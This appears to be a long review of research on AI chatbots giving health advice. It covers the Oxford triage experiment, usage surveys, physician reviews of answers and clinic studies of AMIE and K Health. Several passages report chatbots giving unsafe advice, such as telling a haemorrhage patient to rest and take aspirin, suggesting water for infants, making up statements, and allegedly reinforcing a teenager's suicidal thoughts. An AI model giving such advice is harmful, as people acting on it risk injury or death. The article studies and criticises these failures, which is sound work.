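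The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The researchers chose GPT-4o because the public was most likely to use it, Llama 3 because developers can adapt it into specialised medical models, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before answering. Participants didn't know which model they were using.

Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios as though the illness were their own. The conditions ranged from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, a clot in the lung and the young man's subarachnoid haemorrhage. Participants first had to choose the healthcare service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department or an ambulance. They then had to explain why, naming every medical condition they considered relevant.

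A disposition counted as correct only if it matched the one the doctors had agreed on. The second answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. A program did the matching and allowed for misspellings. It wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two of the 200 answers that the researchers also marked by hand.

### Results

The researchers collected 600 answers from each group, and separately gave the full scenarios to the models.

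| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

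On average, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the models did much worse on conditions and somewhat worse on dispositions.

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of chatbot users succeeded, that odds ratio implies a success rate of about 47% in the control group. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

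No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the correct disposition. Overall, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency of cases. Llama 3 users did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone, but only because the model was right less than half the time.

In a web summary of the study, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The results don't fully support this. Searching seems to have helped people name the illness but not decide where to go, and no group had to rely on judgement alone.

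Compared with the control group, GPT-4o users did no better on the task but were more willing afterwards to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What happened in the conversations

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition much less often when talking to users than when given the full scenario (second row of the table). Many users then left the correct suggestion out of their answers. In Gavi's article for general readers, *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers explain that participants did not always notice the diagnosis or remember it when they summed up.

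Users were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. A chatbot mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were correct. Users named 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked conditions from the conversation at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

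To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. Seven of the 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which could have pointed to gallstones.

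The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, its response focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended that a user in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

GPT-4o gave the opposite advice mentioned earlier in two conversations about the haemorrhage. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), the advice to stay at home included taking aspirin, which could make a bleed worse.

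The two messages were not quite equivalent, because sudden onset is the strongest sign of a haemorrhage and the second user did not mention it. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the second user still needed urgent care.

Users used the chatbots in very different ways. Several asked mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited how useful the replies could be. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said it had "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them. Some users did well. One noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right answer. These examples come from only 30 transcripts, too few to estimate how often such problems occur.

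### Exam scores and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They tested each model on the 236 MedQA questions that involved the conditions in their scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on these questions than its users did on naming conditions, and in 26 of the 30 it scored higher than they did on dispositions.

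Users mostly did not do better on the scenarios where the models had higher exam scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because there were only 6 questions on tinnitus and 10 on subarachnoid haemorrhage, but the exam questions also don't test the things that went wrong in the transcripts.

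The second test replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played the patient, consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. Across ten conversations for each combination, the simulated patients picked the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their disposition score was almost the same as that of the models working alone.

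The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right disposition or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario varied. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher for dispositions and no higher for conditions.

Evidence from customer service suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones and finds the simulated ones wordier, more polite and quicker to supply details such as an order number. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. An assistant tested without vague or irritated customers will look more capable than it is. A simulated patient also has the advantage of training on a great deal of medical text,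 even if its prompt tells it to act as though it knows no medicine.

### Objections to the study

The most common objection is that the participants weren't ill, and that someone with real gallstones is unlikely to forget where it hurts. Bean and colleagues reply that they used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they propose more realistic tests once models succeed on the invented cases.

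The objection explains low scores in general better than it explains the difference between the groups, because the control group had the same invented illnesses. It could still matter if pretending is harder in a conversation than in a search. A searcher can type a few keywords and recognise a matching description, while a chatbot user has to describe symptoms they have only read about. However, *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, finds that these users may also unintentionally omit context and get misleading replies as a result.

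The models are also old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably do better on medical tests, but doubt that this would necessarily help users. Their case is strong for naming conditions, because the models already found a relevant condition in 94.9% of full scenarios, which left little room for more medical knowledge to help. A newer model would have to help by asking better questions or explaining its answer more clearly.

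Better models could help more with dispositions, because the 2024 models were often wrong on their own. But *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tests 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, ten times each, and finds that newer models were not better overall. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time.

Scoring by list also favours longer answers, as it did in the case-conference tests. If the models working alone gave longer lists than the participants, part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% comes from answer length. A user who went to hospital on the chatbot's advice but didn't name a disease would also be scored wrong on conditions. These problems matter less for the comparison with the control group, whose members answered the same question under the same rules, and they don't affect the disposition scores.

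The control group's searches may also have returned AI-written answers. The researchers note that search engines made limited use of AI summaries at the time, and that control participants who left comments had often ended up on the NHS website. If some did rely on AI summaries, the study compared chatbots with a mixture of AI and ordinary web pages. The NHS website may also have improved the control group's results, so people in countries without a trusted public source might gain more from a chatbot.

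Most participants contributed two answers, but the main tests treated all 600 answers in a group as independent, which makes the differences look a little more certain than they are. More importantly, the study used only ten scenarios, all of common conditions, so the exact percentages could change a good deal with a different ten. The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance but added the tests of models alone, the exam questions and the simulated patients afterwards.

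None of these objections gives a good reason to think the chatbots helped. The claim that they made people worse at naming conditions is the weakest, because it depends on how people answered a free-text question. The finding that they didn't improve decisions about where to seek care is stronger, and another trial found the same.

### Ready-made advice

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues tested 600 people in Germany in March 2024. Each person read one of 27 vignettes that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and chose again.

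Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. The researchers had entered the cases into both tools beforehand, so participants did not chat with either one. ChatGPT therefore had the patient's full description, and participants could not leave out a symptom. Either ChatGPT's advice was not good enough or participants did not follow it.

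*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports average accuracy of 47% to 62% for lay people in earlier studies and 58% to 70% for language models. Because this advantage is small, a model could improve people's decisions only if they followed it when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the tools. Some complained of generic answers, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. People trusted a tool more if its advice seemed to be about them personally, and a ready-made answer may seem less personal than a conversation.

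The result for Ada shows that software can improve lay people's decisions, even when they read its advice for only a few minutes. Ada asks a structured series of questions, but the experiment can't show whether that is why it did better, because the advice on the screen also differed in wording and layout.

### Chatbots that ask first

Half of the transcripts began with missing facts, so an obvious remedy is a chatbot that asks for them. Google has run several experiments with such chatbots, using newer models and people's own health questions.

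Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, began with interviews, which showed that people don't always answer a chatbot's questions. In one round, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only 1 of 10 people answered them directly. One person took them for "rhetorical questions". In another round, the chatbot asked questions for four turns before giving any answer, and 8 of 10 people preferred it to a version that answered immediately. This supports Hua and colleagues' worry that patients may never get to questions placed after the advice.

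The final version, called Wayfinding AI, put its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. In a randomised test, 130 people used both it and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The ordinary version asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for Wayfinding AI. People rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better tailored to them, but they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study measured satisfaction, which doesn't show whether the advice was correct.

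*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of chatbots' diagnoses. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people with real symptoms were randomly assigned to talk to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two worked through the standard questions of a medical history, and two chose their own questions. Within two weeks, the researchers asked participants whether a clinician had given them a diagnosis. For 517 participants, a panel of clinicians then judged whether that diagnosis was among the first five on the chatbot's list.

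The four chatbots that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that didn't. Top-5 accuracy was 77.5% for the interviewing chatbots that asked standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. If the 27.6% is a relative gain, the user-led chatbot's top-5 accuracy was about 59%. This is the best evidence so far for the idea that chatbots can recover information users would otherwise leave out by asking questions first. It is still uncertain, because only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis and some may have misremembered it.

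Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, so their results should be compared with the 66% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, not with the 34.5% in that study. Nobody recorded which diagnosis the Fitbit users believed or what they did next. A chatbot that interviews well may get the facts it needs from users, but they may still miss its advice as often as before.

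*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what users take away. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some had a plain chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a minimal prompt. Others had a structured chatbot, built on the same model, that asked about their situation, told them what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Among survey respondents, 73.8% of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those with the plain one. The shares who felt confident about what to ask were 81.4% and 67.1%, respectively.

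Most of the 5,960 people who enrolled never used the chatbot, and only 79 of the survey responses came from users of the plain version, so the gains are less certain than the size of the study suggests. Clinicians who read a sample of the conversations without knowing the study's design also judged the structured chatbot's preparation more thorough, but their ratings and the users' ratings were not significantly correlated. A conversation can leave someone feeling well prepared even if a doctor wouldn't call it good, so surveys can't replace scoring what people decide.

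None of Google's three experiments had a group without a chatbot or scored users' own decisions. They show that the way a chatbot converses matters, but not whether a newer one would now beat a search engine and the NHS website. Repeating the Oxford experiment would answer that fairly cheaply, because Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and code, and the participants cost about £3,000, at £2.25 each. A repeat would need new scenarios, however, because the latest models may have been trained on the old ones.

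## Health questions to chatbots in everyday use

Many people already ask chatbots about their own illnesses. According to OPB, OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. An editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, quoted in HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), gives OpenAI's weekly figure as over 230 million people worldwide. Both numbers come only from OpenAI. Surveys give better evidence of who asks, why, and what they do afterwards.

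### Who asks and what they do next

KFF (2026), a US non-profit that researches health policy, polled a representative sample of 1,343 American adults in February and March. About a third (32%) had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Many more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), although some of those who used a search engine will have read AI summaries they weren't looking for.

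A second poll by KFF (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% use AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. If both polls are accurate, almost everyone who asks a chatbot about health does so every month. That seems unlikely, so the exact percentages probably depend a good deal on how KFF worded the question.

In the first poll, 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, the decision that the triage tests imitate. Most users (65%) said a major reason was that they wanted quick advice. About one in five said they could not afford a doctor. About as many had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment, and this share was 38% among users under 30. When a chatbot gives these people bad advice, the alternative may have been no advice.

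Of people who used AI for physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who used it for mental health. The rest did not necessarily miss care they needed, because many had only looked up general information or wanted a test result explained.

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March survey of 2,093 British adults. Of the 866 who had used a chatbot for health advice, 21% had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response. They make up about 9% of all adults surveyed. Separately, 15% of all adults surveyed had used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service.

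Of the same 866 people, 76% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice at some point. Neither percentage shows whether the advice was right, and King's did not ask what the illness was. Staying at home after reading a chatbot's answer saves a GP's time if the person has a cold, but a person with a clot in the lung may die.

### What people ask about

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of the health questions people ask chatbots. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 health conversations with its chatbot Copilot from January 2026, excluding business and educational accounts. A program removed names and other identifying details, a language model summarised each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations by purpose. The table shows six of the categories.

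| Purpose | Share of conversations | Most common topic | Topic's share of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% | How treatments, medicines or procedures work | 18.8% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 10.9% | New or unexpected symptoms | 32.7% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% | Meal plans and nutrition | 26.6% |
| Existing conditions and their care | 8.0% | Medicines, supplements and treatments | 18.5% |
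| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% | Understanding one's own difficulties | 30.5% |
| Finding care | 3.1% | Finding a nearby clinic or specialist | 43.1% |

Much of the rest was academic work (11.6%) and medical paperwork (9.8%). New symptoms, the subject of most vignettes, made up about 3.6% of health conversations (32.7% of 10.9%). The true share is probably higher, because a person who asks what causes chest pain may have chest pain. Even so, the tests in the earlier sections cover a small part of what people use chatbots for, though mistakes there may do the most harm.

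About one in seven conversations about symptoms or existing conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. In these conversations, even good questions from the chatbot may get poor answers, because the person typing can't feel the symptoms. Questions about symptoms and emotions rose in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed and advice to see a doctor that day is hard to follow.

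No researcher read the original conversations. This protects users' privacy, but it means the analysis does not show whether Copilot's answers were correct or what people did with them.

### Reviews of the answers

For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked the public versions of four chatbots 222 questions in late 2024. They used questions that search engines suggest because many people type them, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They kept only requests for advice on diagnosis or treatment, because bad answers to these are the most likely to hurt somebody.

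Physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a specialist would write, whether because it contained false or outdated content, left out information, failed to ask a necessary question about the patient, was poorly written, or was unsafe. "Unsafe" meant that at least one element of the answer could harm a patient if the patient or a carer acted on it, even if the harm was unlikely.

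Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest problematic answers (21.6%), followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama 3.1 (43.2%). The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. The most common fault was failing to ask a necessary question. Chatbots repeatedly suggested giving water to infants, which can fatally disturb the balance of salts in a young baby's blood. GPT-4o suggested gently shaking a child's head to get play dough out of an ear.

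Some criticisms were stricter. When a parent asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, the physician faulted GPT-4o for not checking that the object was a penny, since a button battery needs emergency removal. A good doctor would ask, though a printed leaflet about swallowed coins might not mention the possibility.

On 133 of the 222 questions, the physician accepted at least one chatbot's answer and rejected at least one other, so whether a person got an acceptable answer depended on which chatbot they used. Differences between raters cannot explain this, because the same physician rated all four answers to a question.

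No second physician checked the ratings, and no doctors answered the questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues think doctors' rate of unsafe answers is far below 5%, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured it. Their estimate of more than 2 million unsafe answers a month is even weaker. They calculate it as 5% of 43 million questions, but the 43 million is a count of American users that appears to come from KFF's 17% in 2024. They also assume that all of those questions are as risky as the ones they selected. Accounting for people who ask several questions a month would raise the estimate, and accounting for the many harmless questions in the Copilot data would lower it.

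Other reviews used harder questions. Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues published an audit of five chatbots in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that raters found 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The questions covered subjects that attract misinformation, such as cancer, vaccines and stem cells. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the researchers worded them to push the models towards bad advice. Because the questions were leading, the result is not an estimate of the error rate for everyday ones. The models were also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022, among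 them.

In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had 34 people at an American university ask chatbots 212 questions of their own about real or imagined problems. Physicians judged about 76% of the answers valid and 67% not harmful. But the questions were entries in a competition, and one $1,000 prize went to the participant whose entries were rated most harmful, so some people had a reason to look for dangerous answers.

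The evidence on current chatbots is limited. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers only one wrist injury. Of the 44 answers, eight were inaccurate or misleading, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The raters judged no answer potentially harmful, but if the chatbots gave harmful advice 5% of the time, a sample of 44 answers would still contain none about one time in ten.

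Real questions are also messier than the ones in these reviews. Duke University School of Medicine describes patients who ask for the next steps after a diagnosis, or the dose of a drug, when the diagnosis or the drug may be wrong. In the Draelos review, when a woman asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o accepted her explanation of the pain and did not mention that back pain can be a sign of early labour.

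### Using a chatbot alongside a doctor

A review of single answers does not cover the following weeks, when a doctor may correct a mistake or the patient may ask again. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients with various conditions to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks, then interviewed them.

The patients used chatbots to weigh up and negotiate decisions about their care, prepare for and follow conversations with clinicians, get emotional support, and make sense of medical terms. One patient with a perforated eardrum did all four at different stages. Cao and colleagues conclude that using chatbots gave patients more say in their care and changed how far they trusted and deferred to their doctors.

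The diaries do not show whether the chatbots' objections to treatment plans were usually sound, so it is unclear whether questioning those plans left patients better or worse off. The researchers told all participants at the start that chatbots do not replace medical care, so these patients may have been more careful than most users.

### Individual cases

The best-known injury involves a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic when it builds up in the body. Digital Trends reports that he was hospitalized with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. The poisoning is well established, but it is less certain what ChatGPT told him, because his doctors could not see the conversation. He may have asked about chloride in a context other than food, or missed a warning in the answer.

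Draelos and colleagues cite a case report about an elderly man who had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. ChatGPT falsely reassured him, and he got care late, but nobody can know how soon he would have sought care without consulting ChatGPT.

Other cases rest on weaker evidence. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) repeats an allegation that ChatGPT reinforced a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts instead of directing the teenager to crisis services. Draelos and colleagues also collected accounts from the news and social media, most of which no journal has reviewed. In some of them ChatGPT reportedly helped, sending a man with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, to an emergency department and helping to explain a boy's spinal condition.

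### Harm that leaves no record

In October 2026, Kaicheng Yang and colleagues argued in *Nature Health* that the bromide case shows a general problem. According to Digital Trends' summary of the paper, a doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart and a drug's harmful effects can be recorded in a reporting system, but a chatbot's advice may be visible only to the user and the company. Doctors, regulators and independent researchers therefore can't look for patterns in it, and nobody is responsible for monitoring the conversations.

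Some of these records are recoverable, because a patient who can still open the chat can show it to a doctor. But the doctor has to think to ask, and a patient who is hallucinating may not be able to help. Draelos and colleagues add that few people will search a patient's chatbot history after the patient dies.

Yang and colleagues want companies to give users access to their chat histories and to build systems that flag harmful advice. They also ask policymakers to consider extending doctors' malpractice liability to companies whose chatbots give medical guidance. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm, but a court would need a record of what the chatbot wrote.

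Case reports can't provide a rate of harm, because the number that reach print depends on three things:

published cases = people who act on the advice × share harmed × share of harms that anyone publishes

Suppose 10 million people act on a chatbot's advice and one case of harm appears in a journal. If journals publish one harm in 10, about 10 people were harmed. If they publish one in 10,000, about 10,000 were. The number of rescues is uncertain in the same way, and there is no reason to expect people to report rescues and injuries equally often, since someone who died of a missed heart attack can't tell the story as a grateful patient can.

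User satisfaction is no better a measure. In KFF's March poll, 92% of those who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied. Most minor illnesses pass on their own. If 950 of 1,000 people with symptoms would recover without treatment, a chatbot that told all 1,000 to rest at home could satisfy 95% of them. Bean and colleagues found that people can like a chatbot that has not helped them.

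The information needed to calculate how often chatbot health advice causes harm is split between the companies, which have the conversations, and hospitals, which know what happened to the users. A reporting system like the one for drugs would link some conversations to outcomes and could reveal a pattern, such as a second bromide poisoning. It still would not give a rate, because most harms would go unreported and nobody would know how many people had followed the same advice safely.

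For that, researchers would have to follow a defined group of users, including those to whom nothing happened, and similar people who did not use a chatbot. Google's Fitbit study, in which few participants later reported a diagnosis, shows that even following the users is hard.

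## Conversational systems with real patients before a clinic visit

Researchers can follow up chatbot users more easily at a clinic, which already holds its patients' records. If a patient talks to a chatbot a few days before an appointment, researchers can compare its list of diagnoses with what the doctors eventually found. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did this in 2025 with AMIE, the system that had outperformed primary-care doctors in typed consultations with actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the results in a preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026.

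### Who took part

The study ran from April to November at a primary-care practice with about 40,000 patients. Participants were adult patients of the practice whose main language was English. They had booked an urgent visit for a single complaint, and the clinic's triage staff had decided that they didn't need emergency care. They also needed a computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant and anyone with a mental-health complaint, since nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems.

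| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Urgent visits booked during the study | 1,452 |
| Agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started the chat | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Also saw the doctor | 98 |

Technical trouble, system failures and departures from the protocol ended 12 of the 114 chats. Screening missed two other patients with excluded complaints, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. It missed them because the reason for the visit in the clinic's record was not what the patient wanted to discuss.

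The preprint and the Lancet version describe the same patients. The preprint counts all 100 who finished the chat, while the Lancet version reports the 98 who also attended their appointment. Two missed it, one because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video visit and the other because the symptoms had gone. The preprint also based its accuracy results on those 98.

Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of its urgent visits, but only 39% of participants reported being 50 or older.

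### Five phases, with a doctor watching

AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without extra medical training. During the chat, it kept an updated summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a note of missing information and a draft plan, and used these to choose its next question. The conversation had five phases:

1. Intake: AMIE asked for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History-taking: it asked about symptoms and medical history, choosing questions according to the diagnoses it was considering.
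3. Checking the diagnosis: it asked further questions to separate the candidates, then summarised what it had understood and invited corrections.
4. Assessment: it presented possible diagnoses and next steps as topics to discuss with the doctor.
5. Wrap-up: it answered questions until the patient ended the chat.

This order keeps the questions ahead of the advice, unlike many of the first replies that Hua and colleagues got from general-purpose chatbots.

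After 50 chats, responses had become so slow that the researchers switched to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine data from two versions of the system.

One of seven internal medicine specialists watched each chat live on a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by it or asked to stop, or if it could cause clinical harm. Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. Within five days, the patient saw a different clinician, who could read the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart, including later tests and specialists' notes, and agreed on a final diagnosis.

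### Corrections without stops

Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but they added to or corrected what AMIE had written. The preprint lists three such remarks. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

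TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the Lancet version lists one hallucination (a made-up statement) and five cases that needed clinical clarification. The hallucination is probably the operation date, the only false statement in the preprint's list. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats, or about 6%. The remark about a possible emergency is the most worrying, because it suggests that AMIE's questions hadn't settled the matter.

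The stop criteria also missed a harm that appeared later. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that one doctor rated the chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE's mention of lymphoma, a blood cancer, might have made the patient anxious.

### Diagnoses and plans

AMIE's top seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients (about 75%) and first for 55 (56%). A list of seven possible diagnoses is more useful to a doctor than to a worried patient.

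The reference diagnoses were also not fully independent of AMIE. A test confirmed the final diagnosis for only 46 patients. For the other 52, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, often about an illness that passed without treatment. The clinician at the visit could read AMIE's list beforehand, and if that list influenced the diagnosis in the chart, it raised AMIE's score. AMIE did slightly better on these 52 patients, but the difference was not significant, and they may have had easier illnesses.

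Three internal medicine specialists then compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plan with the treating clinician's for each patient, without being told which was which. A language model put the plans into the same format, and the researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one. The ratings did not differ significantly for the diagnoses or for the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective.

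The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many had also read AMIE's transcript. AMIE had no examination or record to go on, so it had good reason to consider more diseases and suggest more tests. The lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the plans were equally good, because a study of 98 patients can easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers didn't show AMIE's plans to patients or clinicians, so nobody acted on them, and the safety rating is a judgement of the written plans.

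The raters could often tell the two apart. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless take these results as a sign that the blinding worked.

AMIE became more confident as each conversation went on, whether or not its list of possible diagnoses was right, and its confidence did not predict its accuracy. When the final list was wrong, asking more questions had not improved it. Srirag and colleagues had seen signs of the same pattern. A clinic could not rely on AMIE's confidence to identify patients who need a closer look.

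### What clinicians and patients reported

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read AMIE's report. For the other 44 visits, clinicians said the report helped them prepare in 33 (75%) and may have changed what they did in 25 (57%). They therefore reported that it helped in about a third of all visits, though some who didn't return the survey may also have found it useful.

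In interviews, clinicians compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them. Google's announcement, Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, goes further than this evidence, because every patient used AMIE and there were no ordinary visits for comparison. A paper questionnaire or a call from a nurse might have helped as much.

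Patients thought better of AI after chatting with AMIE, and still did after seeing the doctor. But fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Real patients tended to rate the conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may reflect a limitation of tests with simulated patients.

### What the study can show about unscreened users

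In a single-arm study like this one, everyone receives the same treatment, so there is no comparison group. It can show that patients will finish the chat, that the technology works in a busy clinic and that obvious disasters are uncommon, but it cannot show whether patients do better with AMIE than without it.

Zero stops in 100 chats is still statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, and that limit applies only to similar patients under similar supervision.

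For the general public, the rate of dangerous conversations depends on two groups:

danger rate = e × m + (1 − e) × h

Here, e is the share of users who have an emergency, m is the share of emergencies that the system handles dangerously, and h is the same share for everyone else. The clinic's triage staff had tried to reduce e to zero, so the study provides information about h and almost none about m. Suppose 2% of users have an emergency and the system mishandles 30% of those cases but no others. It would endanger 60 of every 10,000 users, yet a study that had screened out all the emergencies would record no stops at all. (These numbers are invented.)

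The patients also already had an appointment, so a doctor would soon see them whatever AMIE wrote. They did not have to decide whether to seek care, a decision that participants in the Oxford experiment often got wrong. Being watched may also have affected the chats. Brodeur and colleagues note that patients who know a doctor is watching are less likely to challenge the system with claims they found online, and such challenges can lead language models to give unsafe advice.

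### K Health at Cedars-Sinai

K Health, a technology company, runs a virtual urgent-care clinic with Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Before a video visit, patients answer about 25 questions in a five-minute chat. The program combines the answers with the patient's medical record and gives the doctor suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. It uses conventional machine-learning models and rules from clinical guidelines, not a language model.

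Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, using 461 visits from June and July 2024 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The program's advice fully matched the doctor's in 262 of them. Experienced physicians then scored all the mismatches and a sample of the matches, and the researchers weighted the scores to represent all 461.

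| Rating | Program | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

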